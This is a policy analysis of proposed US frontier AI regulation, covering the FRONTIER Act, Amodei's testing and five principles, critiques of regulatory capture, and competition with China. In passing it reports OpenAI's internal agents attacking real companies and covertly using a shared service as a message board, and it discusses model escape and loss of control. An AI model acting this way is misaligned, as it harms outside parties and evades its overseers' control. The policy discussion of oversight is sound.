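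The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, and would stop states from adding duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which would extend the bill to work inside the companies. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

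Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft from the same two legislators, which would have overridden state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told Keith's panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If task length doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold over three years.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need 290 and 67 votes to override a veto, so a strong bill requires either Trump's signature or about 40 Republican votes across the two chambers.

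Trump seems unlikely to sign anything that slows AI down. The Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" it. His administration has also opposed much milder measures. In February, the White House called one of Fiefia's bills "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill, which died in Utah's Senate, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

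The administration does intervene when it sees a reason to. According to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, it took Claude Fable 5 off the market with a letter in June, and in August it was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. It seems to object less to government power over AI than to laws that would fix in advance how the government uses that power.

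### From disclosure to aircraft-style testing

Anthropic used to ask for less. Amodei explains in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. So Anthropic supported disclosure requirements, including the laws in California, New York and Illinois, partly to gather evidence for better rules later.

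He now thinks the evidence has arrived, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He proposes oversight modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks.

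An aircraft maker must prove that its aircraft meets the standard. Under Amodei's June proposal, the government could act if it determined, in light of an outside assessment, that a model was too dangerous. This puts more of the burden of proof on the government, which suits the present state of testing, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the tests missed the danger.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework Anthropic published with the essay. Developers would report on risks at least every six months and on serious security incidents within 15 days. They would hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would keep them from choosing a lenient one. Accenture would probably be ineligible to evaluate Anthropic because the two companies have a joint business.

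### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei proposed going further, with five principles for legislation that would apply to companies at or near the frontier (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026; Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026).

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess the risks before it starts training a new frontier model and before its staff use one, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents publicly.
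2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, but would have to follow a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A limit on self-improvement. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
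5. Pacing by capability threshold. An agency would set safety and security standards for each level of ability, and block the training or deployment of models that reached the level without meeting the standard. It could do so even if a model posed no imminent danger.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod". Control rods slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons. The waiting period is meant to slow AI development similarly when each model helps build the next.

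The fifth principle shifts the burden of proof to developers above a threshold, who would have to show that they met the standard. This is closer to how aircraft and drug approval work.

Amodei wants existing liability to stay in force. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law. Lotz reports that he also wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas.

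All of this would cover the models that current American laws subject only to disclosure and audits. OpenAI would have had to assess the internal model behind the July attack before its staff used it, and an agency could have stopped the work. The agency might not have done so, because an assessment written in the spring might not have predicted that agents would use a shared service as a message board. An evaluator who saw the alarm on 27 June would have had a better chance of stopping the tests.

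Some legislators want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

### The three marks applied

Kapoor and Narayanan published their three marks of an extraordinary intervention six months before Amodei listed his principles, but the marks are easy to apply to the list.

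| Proposal | Acts on anticipated harm | Burdens those not directly responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Slightly | Slightly, where the risk is misuse | No |
| Testing, with power to block | Yes | Yes for misuse, no for escapes | No, if the law defines the process |
| Embedded evaluators | Slightly | Hardly | No |
| 60–90 day wait | Yes | Hardly | No, though an agency could extend it |
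| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes for misuse, no for escapes | No, but the agency would have wide discretion |

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators score low because a company can keep working while it complies. Both are also partly a response to harm that has already happened, because OpenAI's agents attacked real companies. Evaluators do burden companies because they see trade secrets and take up staff time, but banks have operated under supervisors for decades.

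Amodei's proposal includes the power to block a model after testing. Kapoor and Narayanan's second mark counts against this when the worry is misuse, but much less when it is loss of control. If a criminal might use the model to attack a hospital, blocking it restricts the company and all its honest customers because of what someone else might do. But if the model itself might break out during training, the developer is creating the hazard.

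The waiting period has the first mark most clearly, because it would apply to every significantly more capable model whether or not tests had found anything wrong with it. But it would restrict only the developer's own research, so customers could still use the model. Capability thresholds would have a much wider effect, because they could keep a useful model from the public if its developer's security was too weak. The agency's choice of threshold would determine how often that happened.

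None of the five measures bypasses normal government if Congress passes them and courts can review the decisions. The June letter against Fable 5 was much worse in this respect. It restricted a company because of what others might do with its model, and it gave no details that could be checked. The government already uses that kind of power, so a law with a defined procedure could make intervention more ordinary.

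Kapoor and Narayanan write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an intervention is more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative would deal with the risk. They offer resilience as a good alternative for misuse, but less is available for loss of control. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admits that its plans for resilience against runaway AI are far less developed than those for biological and computer attacks.

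### Uranium, encryption and bomb recipes

Nonproliferation means preventing harm by limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even for nuclear weapons it has taken enormous effort and expense. It required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked at all because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to hide.

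They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are well known and open models are only months behind the best. To keep an ability from criminals, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the publication of research. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures where those restrictions would stop. Amodei's list doesn't fully answer them, because it lets an agency raise or lower the threshold at its discretion and so sets no fixed stopping point.

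The nuclear comparison is a weaker argument against pacing frontier development. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only a copy and enough computing power to run it, but training the next frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips and a data centre. Governments can find chips and data centres more easily than a downloaded file. So a law could slow frontier development for a time even if it could not stop older abilities from spreading.

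Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption as an example of a technology that the American government failed to restrict. It limited exports, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the code of an encryption method on T-shirts. Once someone publishes a frontier model's weights, recalling them is about as hopeless as recalling that code.

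A 1995 bill is a more useful precedent. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed criminalising the distribution of bomb-making instructions on the internet. Legislators narrowed the bill before it passed so that it applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. This moved the burden towards the wrongdoer, in line with the second mark. Kapoor and Narayanan also grant that Americans have sometimes accepted more government power because of a new technology, as when dynamite terrorism led to more FBI surveillance.

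For biological risks, they would screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Anthropic's June framework includes many of the same ideas, along with early warning of outbreaks, protective equipment, and help for hospitals and other poorly funded operators of important computer systems. On misuse, therefore, the two sides differ mostly over whether resilience can replace government power to block models.

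Kapoor and Narayanan themselves raise the strongest objection to relying on resilience, which is that it needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, companies and local institutions, and the American government is bad at this. They describe its record so far as underwhelming. An order to one company is quicker and more satisfying, since it puts the cost on the firm that built the model. They still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, because a country will need it for the next technology too. That is sensible, but hospitals with old computers need protection before Congress becomes more efficient.

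### Regulatory capture and the unchecked regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Hot Air accuses Amodei of attempting this. It says the rules he proposes would hold back Anthropic's competitors, and the auditors would come from a small AI safety movement that shares founders, funders and friends with Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar argument in a post that Freedom Bunker quotes. He thinks firms that can afford many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out.

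Hot Air reproduces a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 calculations, when today's best models take about 10^27. A threshold at 1% of the frontier could catch many smaller developers. But according to The Decoder, the framework Anthropic published in June also requires a company to have over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. The critics are right if the sample bill omits this second condition. If the bill includes it, a start-up below both amounts would be exempt even with a model trained with 10^25 calculations.

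The framework would have the criteria reviewed every year and eventually replace computing power with tests of capability. One reason to welcome this is Lawfare's warning that definitions written for today's AI may not fit future systems.

Amodei's positions on liability and state law are evidence against regulatory capture. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for a federal law that cancels stricter state laws, and for immunity if it complies, but he opposes both. OpenAI's proposed framework is more consistent with capture. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specifies preemption of state law far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the system would depend.

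The overlap between Anthropic and its auditors is a more serious problem, because few people outside the companies that build frontier models understand them well enough to inspect them. A regulator that excluded everyone with ties to the safety movement would have little expertise, but if it relied on the movement alone, readers would wonder whom the evaluators were reluctant to offend. Funding auditors publicly and assigning them at random would help.

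Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair to the June essay, which limited the power to block to four named risks and called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. It is a better criticism of the November list because, in Hot Air's outline, the tests would now also cover "other national-security risks", a category with no clear limits. The government's letter against Fable 5 also cited national security. A law that kept the four named risks and required published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would answer most of the objection.

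### Competition with China

The most common argument against slowing down is that China won't. Amodei's law would bind American companies, and Hot Air points out that Chinese developers have released the weights of new flagship models almost every month in 2026. On one index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Chinese companies are also unlikely to let Western auditors in.

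Amodei answers that the American lead is large enough to allow some caution. But if each new generation of models had to wait 90 days and all progress stopped during the wait, two generations would use up six months, at least half of the lead he estimates. His plan therefore depends on also slowing China or getting it to agree to limits. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that he proposes both. The United States would restrict exports of advanced chips and prevent the copying of its models, while seeking an agreement with China to test models before release and limit self-improvement.

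After Amodei's September essay, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. But China's own AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement in AI, so the American and Chinese governments share at least one worry. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes the incident hotline the two governments agreed in September.

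American policy on chips has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China, and Congress is considering stricter controls in the annual defence bill. A government that approves sales on that scale can't easily argue that China is too close behind to allow time for safety tests at home.

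The argument about competition with China applies most to long delays and least to incident reports, audits and evaluators, which take little of a company's time. It doesn't apply to resilience, because a hospital that fixes the security flaws in its computers is safer from both American and Chinese models.
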